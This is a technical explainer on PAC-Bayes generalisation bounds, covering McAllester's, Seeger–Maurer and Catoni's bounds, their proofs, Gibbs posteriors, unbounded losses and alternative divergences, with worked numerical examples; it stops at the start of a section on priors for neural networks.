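# PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds and what they say about transfer between tasks

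## What does a PAC-Bayes bound promise?

PAC-Bayes bounds are theorems of statistical learning theory that put a computable upper limit on the error a learned model will make on new data. The limit depends on the model's error on its training examples and on how far training moved the model from a starting point fixed in advance. It holds with a stated probability. As an illustration, Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives an error of at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term that goes back to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work. "Bayes" refers to the starting point, a probability distribution over models that resembles the prior in Bayesian statistics but serves a different purpose.

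The setting is ordinary supervised learning. A learner has m examples, each an input with its correct label, and looks for a predictor, a rule that maps inputs to labels. A loss between 0 and 1 scores each prediction; in classification it is usually 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The empirical risk r(h) of a predictor h is its average loss on the m training examples. Its risk R(h) is its expected loss on a new example. The learner wants a predictor with low risk but cannot compute the risk, because it depends on the unknown distribution that generates the examples.

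The empirical risk r(h) tends to underestimate the expected risk R(h) when h was selected using the same data. Seldin (2026) gives an extreme example in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. A university has 2m students, and the learner must predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The learner sees m randomly picked students and may choose any mapping from IDs to "even" or "odd". It can choose one that fits all m students, which makes the empirical risk zero. But the sample covers at most half of the students, and the mapping can do no better than guess on the rest, so its expected risk is at least 1/4.

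### Two simpler guarantees

Everything below assumes that the m examples are drawn independently from one distribution and that new examples come from that same distribution. The bounds in this section therefore don't cover Seldin's example of a language model that is trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter.

Take first a predictor that somebody fixed without looking at the m examples. Its losses on them are m independent draws with mean R(h), like flips of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average strays from its mean, then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data,

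R(h) ≤ r(h) + √[ ln(1/δ) / (2m) ].

The probability is over random draws of the sample, since r(h) varies from one draw to the next while R(h) is fixed. If we repeated the exercise with many fresh data sets of size m, we should expect the inequality to fail for at most a fraction δ of them. For the one data set we have, the inequality is either true or false, and we can't determine which from that data alone. For example, a fair coin can land heads 1,000 times in a row, and someone who saw only those flips would wrongly conclude that it was biased.

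This inequality is the test-set bound. To use it, we train a predictor on some examples and count its errors on m held-out ones. With 1,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.039, whatever the model's size or training procedure. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, argued that anyone who reports classification results ought to use this bound. It is hard to beat, but we can't train on the held-out examples. We also can't use them to choose among predictors, because the chosen predictor would then depend on them.

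Suppose instead that the learner uses the same m examples to choose from a list of N predictors written down beforehand. Hoeffding's inequality has a small chance of failing for each predictor, and the chance that it fails for at least one of them is at most the sum of those chances (the union bound). So the learner allows each predictor a failure probability of δ/N, which keeps the total at most δ. This changes ln(1/δ) to ln(N/δ) in the margin. For a million predictors, with m and δ as before, the margin grows from 0.039 to 0.092, which is a surprisingly small increase.

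The shares need not be equal. Seldin treats δ as a "confidence budget" that the learner may divide as they please. If predictor h gets the share P(h)δ, where the weights P(h) add up to at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h on the list at once,

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ].

The bound for each predictor h includes the term ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the predictor's prior weight. This term is 0.69 for a predictor with weight 1/2 and 13.8 for one with weight one in a million. The list of predictors can be infinite, as long as it is countable. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, points out that one can think of the logarithm as a description length. A predictor that takes b bits to write down gets weight 2^(−b), so the term is 0.69b. The one firm condition is that the learner fixes the weights before seeing the data. The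 proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each predictor with failure probability P(h)δ, and that step fails if P(h) depends on the sample.

In the birthday problem there are 2^(2m) mappings. With equal weights, each mapping has a penalty of 2m ln 2, and the margin is at least 0.83. A margin that large is not useful, but it is consistent with the true figure, which is at least 1/4.

### McAllester's bound

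A neural network has real-valued parameters, so a smooth distribution over them gives every single setting probability zero, which makes the penalty ln(1/P(h)) infinite. PAC-Bayes avoids this by letting the learner choose a distribution over predictors rather than one predictor.

The prior P is now any probability distribution over predictors that the learner chooses without looking at the data. The posterior Q is any distribution that the learner chooses afterwards. A randomised predictor draws a fresh h from Q each time it has to make a prediction. Its risk R(Q) is the average of R(h) over draws from Q, and its empirical risk r(Q) is the average of r(h). The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) takes the place of the logarithm of one over the weight:

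KL(Q||P) = the average, over h drawn from Q, of ln( Q(h) / P(h) ).

The divergence is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. It is zero when Q equals P, positive otherwise, and infinite if Q puts probability where P puts none. If Q puts all its probability on one predictor h from a countable list, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), the same penalty as before.

Spreading Q out lowers its KL divergence from the prior. In the birthday problem, with equal prior weight on every mapping, Q can be uniform over all the mappings that agree with the sample instead of picking one of them. If the sample contains k different students, Q covers a fraction 2 to the power −k of the mappings, and the KL divergence is k ln 2. Since k is at most m, this is at most half of the 2m ln 2 for a single mapping. The divergence is smaller because the learner no longer chooses between birthdays that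 the data gave no information about, which Seldin calls the active avoidance of selection.

McAllester's bound, in the form that Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) give, runs as follows. For any prior P fixed before the data, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the m examples, for all posteriors Q at once,

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √[ (KL(Q||P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m) ].

The average risk of the randomised predictor exceeds its average training error by no more than a margin that grows with the distance from prior to posterior and shrinks as the number of examples increases. The next section proves this and gives tighter forms. Because the bound holds for all posteriors at once, the learner can look at the data, try many posteriors by any method, stop the search early, keep whichever one makes the right-hand side smallest, and still quote the bound for it.

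With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a margin of 0.1 allows a numerator of 20 nats. The term ln(2√m/δ) accounts for 7.1 of them, so the posterior can be at most about 13 nats from the prior. At a distance of a little under 2,000 nats, the margin reaches 1 and the bound is vacuous, because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent anyway. If the posterior equals the prior, the margin is 0.060, compared with 0.039 for the test-set bound on the same number of examples. The PAC-Bayes margin is larger because its guarantee holds for every Q.

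The bound took a few years to reach this form. *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997) first linked Bayesian methods to guarantees of this type. According to Shawe-Taylor's *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, the 1997 bound used the volume of the largest sphere that fits inside the set of predictors with no training errors, and it got worse as the dimension of the space increased. *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1998) proved the weighted-list bound and a first version for continuous classes, in which the posterior had to be the prior restricted to a subset and rescaled. McAllester's second conference paper, in 1999, allowed arbitrary posteriors. His 2003 article has the cleaner statement that later authors cite, with slightly looser constants. It has ln(1/δ) + ln m + 2 in place of ln(2√m/δ), and 2m − 1 in place of 2m.

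### KL divergence as distance moved

For neural networks the usual choice for both distributions is a Gaussian, and then the KL divergence has a simple geometric meaning. Let the prior be a Gaussian centred at a parameter vector w₀, with the same variance σ² in every direction, and let the posterior be a Gaussian with that variance centred at w, the parameters that training found. The normalising constants cancel, so at a parameter vector v

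ln( Q(v) / P(v) ) = ( |v − w₀|² − |v − w|² ) / (2σ²).

A draw from Q has the form v = w + σz, where z is standard Gaussian noise. Putting this in gives

ln( Q(v) / P(v) ) = ( |w − w₀|² + 2σ z·(w − w₀) ) / (2σ²).

The noise z averages to zero, the second term drops out, and what remains is

KL(Q||P) = |w − w₀|² / (2σ²).

So the divergence is half the squared distance that training moved the parameters, measured in units of the noise level σ. It does not depend directly on the number of parameters. Moving a million parameters by one σ each gives a divergence of 500,000 nats, while moving them by a thousandth of σ each gives half a nat. With the 13 nats from the example above, a learner could move about 25 parameters by one σ each.

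Doubling σ divides the KL divergence by four, but it also doubles the size of the noise in the randomised predictor. The draws from Q then land further from w, and if the network is sensitive to its parameters, r(Q) rises. A small bound therefore needs a w that lies close to w₀ or tolerates a lot of noise.

### What happens if the prior is wrong

A bad prior loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it, because the theorem doesn't require the prior to be true or even plausible. For example, with σ = 1 and 1,000 examples, a prior centred at distance 4 from the learned parameters gives a KL divergence of 8 nats and a margin of 0.087. With the same posterior and examples, a prior centred at distance 40 gives a divergence of 800 nats and a margin of 0.64. Each bound holds with probability at least 0.95, but the second is much less informative. The bound is no longer valid if the prior is chosen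 after looking at the examples used in the bound, for instance by moving w₀ closer to w once w is known.

This is the main difference from Bayesian inference. There, the prior and likelihood together express an assumption about how the data arose, Bayes' rule determines the posterior, and the resulting probabilities are only as credible as that assumption. McAllester cites experiments in which Bayesian algorithms tended to overfit when their assumptions failed. A PAC-Bayes bound does not depend on such assumptions, and its probability refers to the draw of the data, not to degrees of belief about which predictor is correct. In *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1999), the journal version of his first paper, McAllester says he wanted to combine a prior that encodes what one expects of the problem with a guarantee that holds for every distribution of independent examples.

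The learner may also choose any posterior. If it is the one from Bayes' rule, the bound gives a guarantee for a Bayesian method whether or not the method's model of the data is right. But Seldin notes that the posterior with the smallest bound is typically different. One reason is that it depends on the loss the learner wants to keep small, whereas the Bayes posterior does not.

### The difference from bounds on a whole class

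The older route to guarantees for infinite sets of predictors goes through the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of points that a class of predictors can label in every possible way; for linear classifiers on k inputs it is k + 1. For a class of VC dimension d, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class satisfies

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √[ 8 ln( 2((2m)^d + 1)/δ ) / m ].

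For a linear classifier on nine inputs and 1,000 examples, at δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.80. The constants in this version are loose, so the exact value matters less than the fact that the margin is the same for every classifier in the class, including one that an expert would have guessed before seeing any data. Seldin compares VC bounds to a buffet where guests pay at the entrance, and PAC-Bayes bounds to a restaurant where they pay on the way out for the dishes they took. Viallard and colleagues make the same criticism more formally, arguing that a bound that has to hold for the worst predictor in the class is hard to get below 1.

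The birthday problem shows the difference clearly. The class of all mappings has VC dimension 2m, so the VC bound is vacuous for any data. When birthdays are random, the PAC-Bayes bound must also be poor, because the risk is at least 1/4 while the training error is zero. But suppose, with the same class, that the registrar had given odd IDs to the students with odd birthdays, and that the learner had put a prior weight of one in a thousand on that rule. The rule would fit the sample, its prior weight would contribute 6.9 nats to the bound's complexity term, and with 1,000 examples the weighted-list bound would limit its risk to 0.07.

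VC bounds still have the advantage that they need no prior and apply to the single predictor the learner returns, whereas McAllester's bound limits the average risk over random draws from Q. Most people who train a network intend to use one fixed set of parameters, so they need a further argument to get from the average to that single network.

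## Why does the bound hold, and how is it calculated?

McAllester's bound holds for every posterior at once, including the infinitely many posteriors over a continuous set of predictors. The proof compares each posterior with the same prior, because a union bound would have to divide δ among infinitely many posteriors. This comparison uses an inequality that involves no randomness, so the only random quantity left is an average over the prior. A limit on that average gives a limit for all posteriors. With small changes, the same argument yields a tighter bound than McAllester's and another that is easier to minimise.

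### The change-of-measure inequality

Let φ be any function that assigns a number to each predictor. Write E_Q[φ] for the average of φ(h) over predictors drawn from Q, and E_P[φ] for the average over the prior. Then for every Q,

E_Q[φ] ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln E_P[e^φ].

Kullback knew this for finite sets of predictors, and Donsker and Varadhan proved the general case. Alquier gives a short proof. Reweight the prior by e^φ to get a new distribution G, with G(h) = P(h)e^φ(h) / E_P[e^φ]. Writing out the definition of the divergence from G gives

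KL(Q||G) = KL(Q||P) − E_Q[φ] + ln E_P[e^φ].

A KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least zero, which proves the inequality. It becomes an equality when Q = G.

Suppose a thousand predictors have equal prior weight, and φ is 10 for one of them and 0 for the rest. A posterior that puts all its weight on that one has E_Q[φ] = 10. Its KL divergence is ln 1000 = 6.91, and ln E_P[e^φ] is 3.14, so the inequality is 10 ≤ 10.05. The exponential magnifies large values of φ so strongly that even a predictor with a thousandth of the prior weight noticeably raises the average of e^φ over the prior.

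### From one predictor to all posteriors

Now let φ measure how badly the sample misrepresents a predictor's risk. The choice that gives the tight bound is φ(h) = m·kl(r(h)|R(h)), where the binary kl is the KL divergence between two coin flips:

kl(q|p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)).

kl(q|p) is zero when q = p and grows as q and p move apart. Seldin shows that if a predictor's true error rate is p, the chance that it errs on exactly a fraction q of m examples lies between e^(−m·kl(q|p))/(m+1) and e^(−m·kl(q|p)). So m·kl(q|p) is roughly the surprise, in nats, of seeing that fraction of errors.

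For one predictor that the learner fixed before seeing the data, the expected value of e^φ over random samples is the sum, over all possible error counts, of the count's probability times its e^φ. The probability contains the factor e^(−m·kl), which cancels the e^(m·kl) from e^φ. The remaining term for a count of k is the probability that a coin with bias k/m lands heads exactly k times in m flips. Each term is at most 1 and there are m + 1 possible counts, so the expected value is at most m + 1. In 2004, Maurer improved this limit to 2√m by estimating the same sum more carefully, and showed that the expected value is never below √m when the error rate is strictly between 0 and 1. He also showed that losses between 0 and 1 give an expected value no larger than coin flips with the same mean do, so the limit of 2√m covers them too.

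The next step is to average over the prior. Define

Z = E_P[ e^(m·kl(r(h)|R(h))) ].

Z depends on the sample through r(h), so it is random. Its expected value is an average over samples of an average over predictors. The prior doesn't depend on the sample, so we can swap the order of the two averages. For each fixed predictor, the average over samples is at most 2√m, so the expected value of Z is also at most 2√m.

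Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative random quantity can exceed a multiple of its mean: it exceeds 1/δ times the mean with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, Z is at most 2√m/δ. Putting this into the change-of-measure inequality gives, for all Q at once,

E_Q[ m·kl(r(h)|R(h)) ] ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln(2√m/δ).

The statement covers all posteriors because the only event that can go wrong concerns Z, and Z does not involve Q.

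The left-hand side is still an average of divergences, one for each predictor, whereas the learner wants a statement about the average risk. Jensen's inequality closes the gap. The binary kl is a convex function of its two arguments, so the kl between the averages is at most the average of the kls. Dividing by m gives

kl( r(Q) | R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q||P) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m.

This is the Seeger–Maurer bound. Langford and Seeger proved the first versions in 2001 and 2002, and Maurer supplied the term 2√m.

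The 2√m factor loosens the bound, adding ln(2√m) = 4.1 nats at m = 1,000. For a single predictor fixed in advance, a direct argument gives kl(r(h)|R(h)) ≤ ln(1/δ)/m, without this factor. But Seldin notes that this argument can't be combined with the change of measure because it doesn't use the exponential average. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, note that Maurer's analysis also allows 2 + √(2m) in place of 2√m, which saves 0.3 nats at m = 1,000.

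Only the limit of 2√m in the argument is specific to the binary kl. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) contains a compact proof for any convex function of training error and risk, which applies Jensen's inequality, the change of measure and Markov's inequality in that order. Each function gives a different bound, provided we can limit its exponential average without knowing the distribution of the data. According to Alquier, it seems that no function gives a smaller bound on average than the binary kl, apart from the ln(2√m) term.

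### The step that fails when the prior depends on the data

The change of measure holds for any two distributions, and Markov's and Jensen's inequalities apply however the prior was chosen, but the exchange of averages requires a prior that does not depend on the sample. If the learner builds the prior from the sample, the average over the prior uses a different distribution for each sample, so we cannot fix a predictor and average over samples first.

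The birthday problem from the previous section shows how badly the bound can fail when the prior depends on the training data. Suppose the learner looks at the m students, picks a mapping that fits all of them, and then chooses a prior that puts all its weight on that mapping. Its training error is zero and its expected risk is at least 1/4. Since kl(0|R) = −ln(1−R), the expected value of Z is at least (4/3)^m. For m = 1,000 that is about e^288, but the proof requires at most 63. If the learner also used this prior as the posterior, the KL divergence would be zero and the formula would give a risk of at most 0.007.

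A learner can still use data to choose a prior, as long as the bound is calculated on different examples. The proof then applies to this second set because the prior was chosen without using it.

### From kl to a number

The Seeger–Maurer bound limits the risk only indirectly. If b is its right-hand side, the certificate is the largest p for which kl(r(Q)|p) ≤ b. No formula exists for this inverse, but kl(q|p) rises steadily as p moves from q up to 1, so a computer can find p by repeatedly halving an interval. Twenty halvings determine p to within about a millionth.

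With m = 1,000 examples, a training error of 0.02, a KL divergence of 20 nats and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 7.14, so b = (20 + 7.14)/1,000 = 0.02714. At p = 0.07, kl(0.02|p) is 0.0263, which is below b, and at p = 0.072 it is 0.0278, which is above b. Repeatedly halving the interval between these two values gives p ≈ 0.0711. So with probability at least 0.95 over the draw of the sample, the randomised predictor's error rate on new examples is at most 7.1 per cent.

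Replacing kl with a smaller, simpler expression gives an explicit formula. Pinsker's inequality, kl(q|p) ≥ 2(p−q)², leads to R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √(b/2), which is McAllester's bound as stated in the previous section. For the same example it gives 0.1365, nearly twice the value from using kl directly, because Pinsker's inequality is close to equality only when the error rates are near 1/2. If the true error rate were 0.1365, a training error of 0.02 would carry about 86 nats of surprise, though 27 are enough to rule out a risk.

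For small error rates, a refined version of Pinsker's inequality, kl(q|p) ≥ (p−q)²/(2p) when p > q, is tighter and gives R(Q) − r(Q) ≤ √(2R(Q)b). Rivasplata and colleagues solved this inequality for R(Q) in 2019, and Tolstikhin and Seldin had used a slightly looser solution in 2013. With b fixed at 0.02714, the four methods compare as follows.

| Upper limit on R(Q), where q is the training error | q = 0 | q = 0.02 | q = 0.30 |
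|---|---|---|---|
| Pinsker: q + √(b/2) | 0.1165 | 0.1365 | 0.4165 |
| Tolstikhin and Seldin: q + √(2qb) + 2b | 0.0543 | 0.1072 | 0.4819 |
| Rivasplata and colleagues: q + b + √(2qb + b²) | 0.0543 | 0.0898 | 0.4576 |
| Numerical inversion | 0.0268 | 0.0711 | 0.4126 |

Numerical inversion always gives the tightest bound, since the other three formulas are relaxations of it. But at a training error of 0.30, it improves on Pinsker by less than 0.004, and both refined formulas are looser than Pinsker. The best formula therefore depends on how well the model fits the training data. For a final certificate, there is little reason to use any of them, because the exact inverse takes only a few lines of code.

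The column for zero training error shows the fast rate. When q = 0, the inverse is 1 − e^(−b), which is just under b, and b shrinks roughly like 1/m, whereas Pinsker's margin shrinks like 1/√m. Increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to 4,000, with the divergence fixed at 20 nats, lowers the bound from inversion from 0.0268 to 0.0069, but lowers Pinsker's only from 0.1165 to 0.0590. The rate is faster because the number of errors fluctuates most when the error rate is 1/2 and hardly at all when it is close to zero, so a perfect score on many examples is strong evidence of a low error rate. Networks that classify all their training examples correctly can benefit from this faster rate.

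The same inequality also bounds the risk from below, with no change to δ, because kl increases as the true risk moves away from the empirical risk in either direction. In the example, the risk is at least 0.002.

The bound can still be loose when losses take values strictly between 0 and 1, because the proof treats them as coin flips with the same mean, and coin flips have the largest variance that the mean allows. Seldin's extreme case is a loss that always equals 1/2. Its sample average equals its expected value, but the kl inequality still leaves a margin of order 1/√m. Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed splitting such a loss into several pieces that behave more like coin flips and applying the kl inequality to each piece, though the union bound over the pieces loosens the result somewhat.

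### Catoni's linear bound and the Gibbs posterior

The Seeger–Maurer bound is good for evaluating a posterior but awkward for finding one, since it is not convex in Q. Catoni's bound is simpler. Go through the proof again with φ(h) = λ(R(h) − r(h)), where λ is a positive constant that the learner fixes in advance. Hoeffding's inequality, in its exponential form, limits the expected value of e^φ for a fixed predictor to e^(λ²/(8m)). Averaging over the prior, exchanging the averages and applying Markov's inequality as before gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

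R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + ( KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ) )/λ + λ/(8m).

Jensen's inequality is unnecessary here because φ is already linear in the risk and the training error.

For a fixed λ, only r(Q) + KL(Q||P)/λ depends on the posterior, and the proof of the change-of-measure inequality tells us which posterior makes it smallest. Put φ = −λr in the identity for KL(Q||G) and divide by λ:

r(Q) + KL(Q||P)/λ = KL(Q||G)/λ − (1/λ) ln E_P[e^(−λr)].

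The last term doesn't depend on Q, and the divergence from G is smallest, namely zero, when Q = G. So the best posterior is

G(h) = P(h) e^(−λr(h)) / E_P[e^(−λr)].

The Gibbs posterior multiplies each predictor's prior weight by a factor that falls exponentially with its training error, r(h). When λ is close to zero, the posterior barely differs from the prior. As λ grows, it concentrates on the predictors with the fewest training errors. It has the form of a Bayesian posterior with −λr(h) in place of the log-likelihood.

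Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, give an example that one can work out by hand. There are two predictors with prior weight 1/2 each. On 500 examples one makes no errors and the other is wrong half the time. Let λ = 100 (they use the reciprocal, 0.01) and δ = 0.05. The Gibbs posterior multiplies the weight of the bad predictor by e^(−50), so practically all the probability goes to the good one, and the KL divergence is ln 2 = 0.69. The bound is then

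0 + (0.69 + 3.00)/100 + 100/4,000 = 0.062.

The average training error under the prior was 0.25, so learning improved the guarantee a great deal with a divergence from the prior of 0.69 nats. A contrasting example uses a prior that puts all its weight on one predictor with a training error of 0.1. The posterior must equal this prior, since any other posterior has infinite divergence from it, so the certificate is 0.1 + 0.03 + 0.025 = 0.155. This is worse than the first certificate, even though the average training error under this prior is lower. By the identity above, the smallest value of the bound depends on the prior only through E_P[e^(−λr)], and for large λ the predictors with very low training error dominate that average.

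However, Catoni's linear bound does not have a fast rate. In the two-predictor example it is 0.062, while the Seeger–Maurer bound for the same posterior is 0.015, about a quarter as large.

For a neural network nobody can compute the Gibbs posterior exactly, because the normalising average runs over all settings of the parameters. The usual way out is to minimise the bound over Gaussian posteriors only. If the posterior has centre w and variance s², and the prior has centre w₀ and variance σ², then with d parameters

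KL(Q||P) = |w − w₀|²/(2σ²) + (d/2)( s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1 ).

The first term is the squared distance from the previous section. The second is zero when the variances are equal and otherwise proportional to the number of parameters. A posterior with half the prior's noise level adds 0.32 nats per parameter, or 320,000 nats for a million parameters. Seldin also warns that the restriction to Gaussians can destroy convexity, so a numerical search may stop at a posterior that isn't the best.

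### Why λ can't be tuned freely on the data

In example one, the margin of Catoni's linear bound is 0.107 with λ = 429, 0.242 with λ = 100, and 0.261 with λ = 2,000. The best λ is √(8m(KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ))), which depends on the data because KL(Q||P) does.

The theorem's guarantee does not cover a λ optimised on the data, because it allows a failure probability of δ for each λ separately, and different values can fail on different samples. A learner who picks the most favourable λ afterwards is choosing among infinitely many statements, which is the same selection problem that the bound was meant to solve. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point to papers by Guedj and Pujol and by Hellström and Durisi that optimise λ without accounting for this selection; Hellström and Durisi later corrected theirs.

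Sometimes the best λ is known in advance. If the prior is uniform over N predictors and the learner will pick just one, the divergence is ln N whichever it picks, and Catoni's bound with the right λ reduces to the ordinary union bound. In general, the learner can fix a finite grid of λ values and apply the union bound to them, which adds the logarithm of the grid's size to the numerator. Alquier compares two grids. The whole numbers from 1 to m add ln m, which is 6.9 nats for m = 1,000. For the same m, there are only seven powers of e between 1 and m, so that grid adds 1.9 nats. In example one, the second grid gives a margin of 0.112, only 0.005 more than a lucky guess of λ would give.

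Another approach is to start from the Seeger–Maurer bound, which has no constant in it, and introduce one afterwards. From R(Q) − r(Q) ≤ √(2R(Q)b), the inequality √(xy) ≤ (cx + y/c)/2 leads to

R(Q) ≤ r(Q)/(1 − c/2) + b/( c(1 − c/2) ), for every c between 0 and 2.

Thiemann and colleagues published this bound in 2017. The learner may choose c after seeing the data, because the steps after the Seeger–Maurer bound are only algebra and add no chance of failure. For a fixed c, the best posterior is again a Gibbs posterior, with cm in place of λ, and for a fixed posterior, a formula gives the best c. Alternating between the two lowers the bound at every step but may not reach the lowest possible value. In example one, the best c is 0.78 and the result is 0.0898, the same as in the third row of the table.

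Catoni's 2007 monograph has a tighter bound that also contains a constant. With C = λ/m it is

R(Q) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −C·r(Q) − (KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ))/m ) ] / ( 1 − e^(−C) ).

This bound comes from using the general proof with a function whose exponential average is exactly 1 for losses of 0 or 1, so the ln(2√m) term disappears. In example one, a learner who happened to fix C = 1.24 beforehand would get 0.0657, which is lower than the 0.0711 from numerical inversion. With C = 0.2 the result is 0.147, and with C = 5 it is 0.117. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues proved that a version of this bound holds for all values of C at once if the logarithmic term is restored. The best C then gives 0.0711 again, so avoiding the need to guess C raises the bound by 0.0054 in this example. They also showed that the posterior that minimises the Seeger–Maurer bound is a Gibbs posterior, with a constant that depends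 on the data.

### Losses without an upper limit

Everything above assumes losses between 0 and 1, but squared error and cross-entropy have no upper limit. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers and language models, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. To see why unbounded losses are a problem, suppose a predictor has a loss of 10,000 on one example in 10,000 and zero on the rest. Its risk is 1, but with probability 0.90 a sample of 1,000 examples will contain no losses, and the predictor will be indistinguishable from a perfect one on that sample.

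In the proof the trouble appears in the exponential average. Hoeffding's inequality supplied the limit e^(λ²/(8m)) without any knowledge of the data distribution, and for unbounded losses there is no such universal limit. Someone has to assume one. Casado, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds for unbounded losses*, describe a common form of the assumption. For each predictor, consider ln E[e^(t(R(h) − loss))], the cumulant generating function of the loss, which describes how its tails behave. If a known function ψ(t) lies above it for every predictor, then

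R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + ( KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ) )/(tm) + ψ(t)/t.

For losses between 0 and 1, we can take ψ(t) = t²/8, and setting t = λ/m gives Catoni's linear bound. For the predictor with the rare loss of 10,000, ψ(t)/t must be at least 0.99 at t = 0.01, so the bound adds back nearly all of the risk missing from the sample.

A single ψ has to cover the worst predictor in the class, which can make the bound very loose. Casado and colleagues trained the InceptionV3 image network on the CIFAR-10 dataset in several ways. The variance of its log-loss was 3.58 after ordinary training, 2.21 with a penalty on large weights and 12.6 after training on shuffled labels. A ψ that covers the last network is far too pessimistic for the other two. Their bound instead gives each predictor its own ψ. The posterior that minimises this bound is no longer a Gibbs posterior in general, because it also favours predictors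 whose losses have lighter tails. In some cases this amounts to a penalty on the size of the weights. They can also optimise the constant t exactly, without a grid, in exchange for an extra term of about ln m.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues reach a similar goal by dividing the possible samples into groups and choosing a constant for each group. One of their bounds requires only a limit on the second moment of the loss, a much weaker assumption than a limit on an exponential average. They also show how to make any PAC-Bayes bound hold at every sample size at once, though this makes the bound slightly looser.

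*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) instead uses the fact that the cross-entropy of a fixed network is often bounded when the inputs come from a bounded region, even though no single limit works for all networks. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to each network with its own limit. The average over the prior still has to be finite, so the prior must give little weight to networks whose losses can be very large.

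These results weaken the assumption or make it more specific, but none removes it. A bound for unbounded losses is only as reliable as its assumption about the tails, which the sample can't fully verify. For a certificate, a bounded loss such as the error rate is often simpler.

### Other measures of distance

Beck, Ochs and Fadili (2026) object in *Optimal Transport PAC-Bayes Bounds* that the KL divergence takes no account of geometry. If a prior is spread over weights that are multiples of 0.001, and the posterior over the same grid shifted by 0.0005, the two distributions describe nearly identical networks. The KL divergence between them is nevertheless infinite, because they have no point in common. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also cite several studies of learning algorithms that generalise well even though their KL divergence is large enough to make the bound vacuous.

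A replacement needs a change-of-measure inequality of its own. The chi-squared divergence is the easiest case. It is defined by 1 + χ²(Q||P) = E_P[(Q/P)²]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average gap between risk and training error under Q is at most √(1 + χ²(Q||P)) times the root-mean-square gap under P. For a fixed predictor the expected squared gap is the variance of its loss divided by m. If V is a limit on the prior average of these variances, exchanging the averages and applying Markov's inequality gives

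R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( (1 + χ²(Q||P)) V / (mδ) ).

This bound also holds for unbounded losses as long as V is finite, so changing the divergence is another way to handle heavy tails. But the bound can be much looser, because it contains 1/δ where the earlier ones contain ln(1/δ), and because the χ² divergence can be enormous. For two Gaussians with equal variance, 1 + χ² is e raised to twice the KL divergence. With 1,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and V = 1/4, the χ² bound's margin is 0.19 when the KL divergence is 1 nat, compared with 0.064 for McAllester's bound. When the KL divergence is 20 nats, the χ² bound's margin is over 30 million.

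*A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) uses the data processing inequality to derive bounds for a family of divergences that includes chi-squared, Rényi and Hellinger. By this inequality, applying the same operation to two distributions can't increase the divergence between them. The operation can simply be checking whether some event occurred, such as a large gap between risk and training error. Limiting the divergence therefore limits how much more likely the event can be under one distribution than under the other. The resulting bounds reduce to the weighted-list bound in special cases and can be tighter than the usual PAC-Bayes bound.

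Beck and colleagues move further from KL by using optimal transport distances, including total variation and the Wasserstein distances. A Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move to turn the prior into the posterior, so in the grid example it is 0.0005 rather than infinite. Such distances are useful when nearby parameters give similar losses, but Picard-Weibel and colleagues show that this condition alone is not enough. Suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance in parameter space. Then the gap between risk and training error changes by at most 2L per unit. A learner who starts from a fixed predictor and adds a penalty of 2L times the distance can never improve the guarantee, because the training error falls by at most L per unit while the penalty rises by 2L. A bound of this type needs a better estimate of how fast the gap changes before learning can improve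 the guarantee.

One can also keep the KL divergence but apply it to something other than the raw weights. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so multiplying the weights into a unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten doesn't affect the network's output. The KL divergence between distributions over weights still counts the two versions as different. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) compares the prior and posterior after a mapping that removes such differences. By the data processing inequality, the mapping cannot increase the divergence, and the same approach works for other divergences that have a change-of-measure inequality. However, while the divergence between two Gaussians over weights has a one-line formula, the divergence after the mapping is generally much harder to evaluate.

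## How can a prior be good enough for a neural network?

A PAC-Bayes bound holds for any prior chosen before seeing the data, but for a neural network most priors make it vacuous. If a network with a million weights makes no errors on m = 55,000 training examples, the Seeger–Maurer bound on its error rate is about 1 − e^(−KL/m), ignoring the logarithmic term. To certify an error rate below 50 per cent, the KL divergence must stay below about 38,000 nats, or 0.038 nats per weight.

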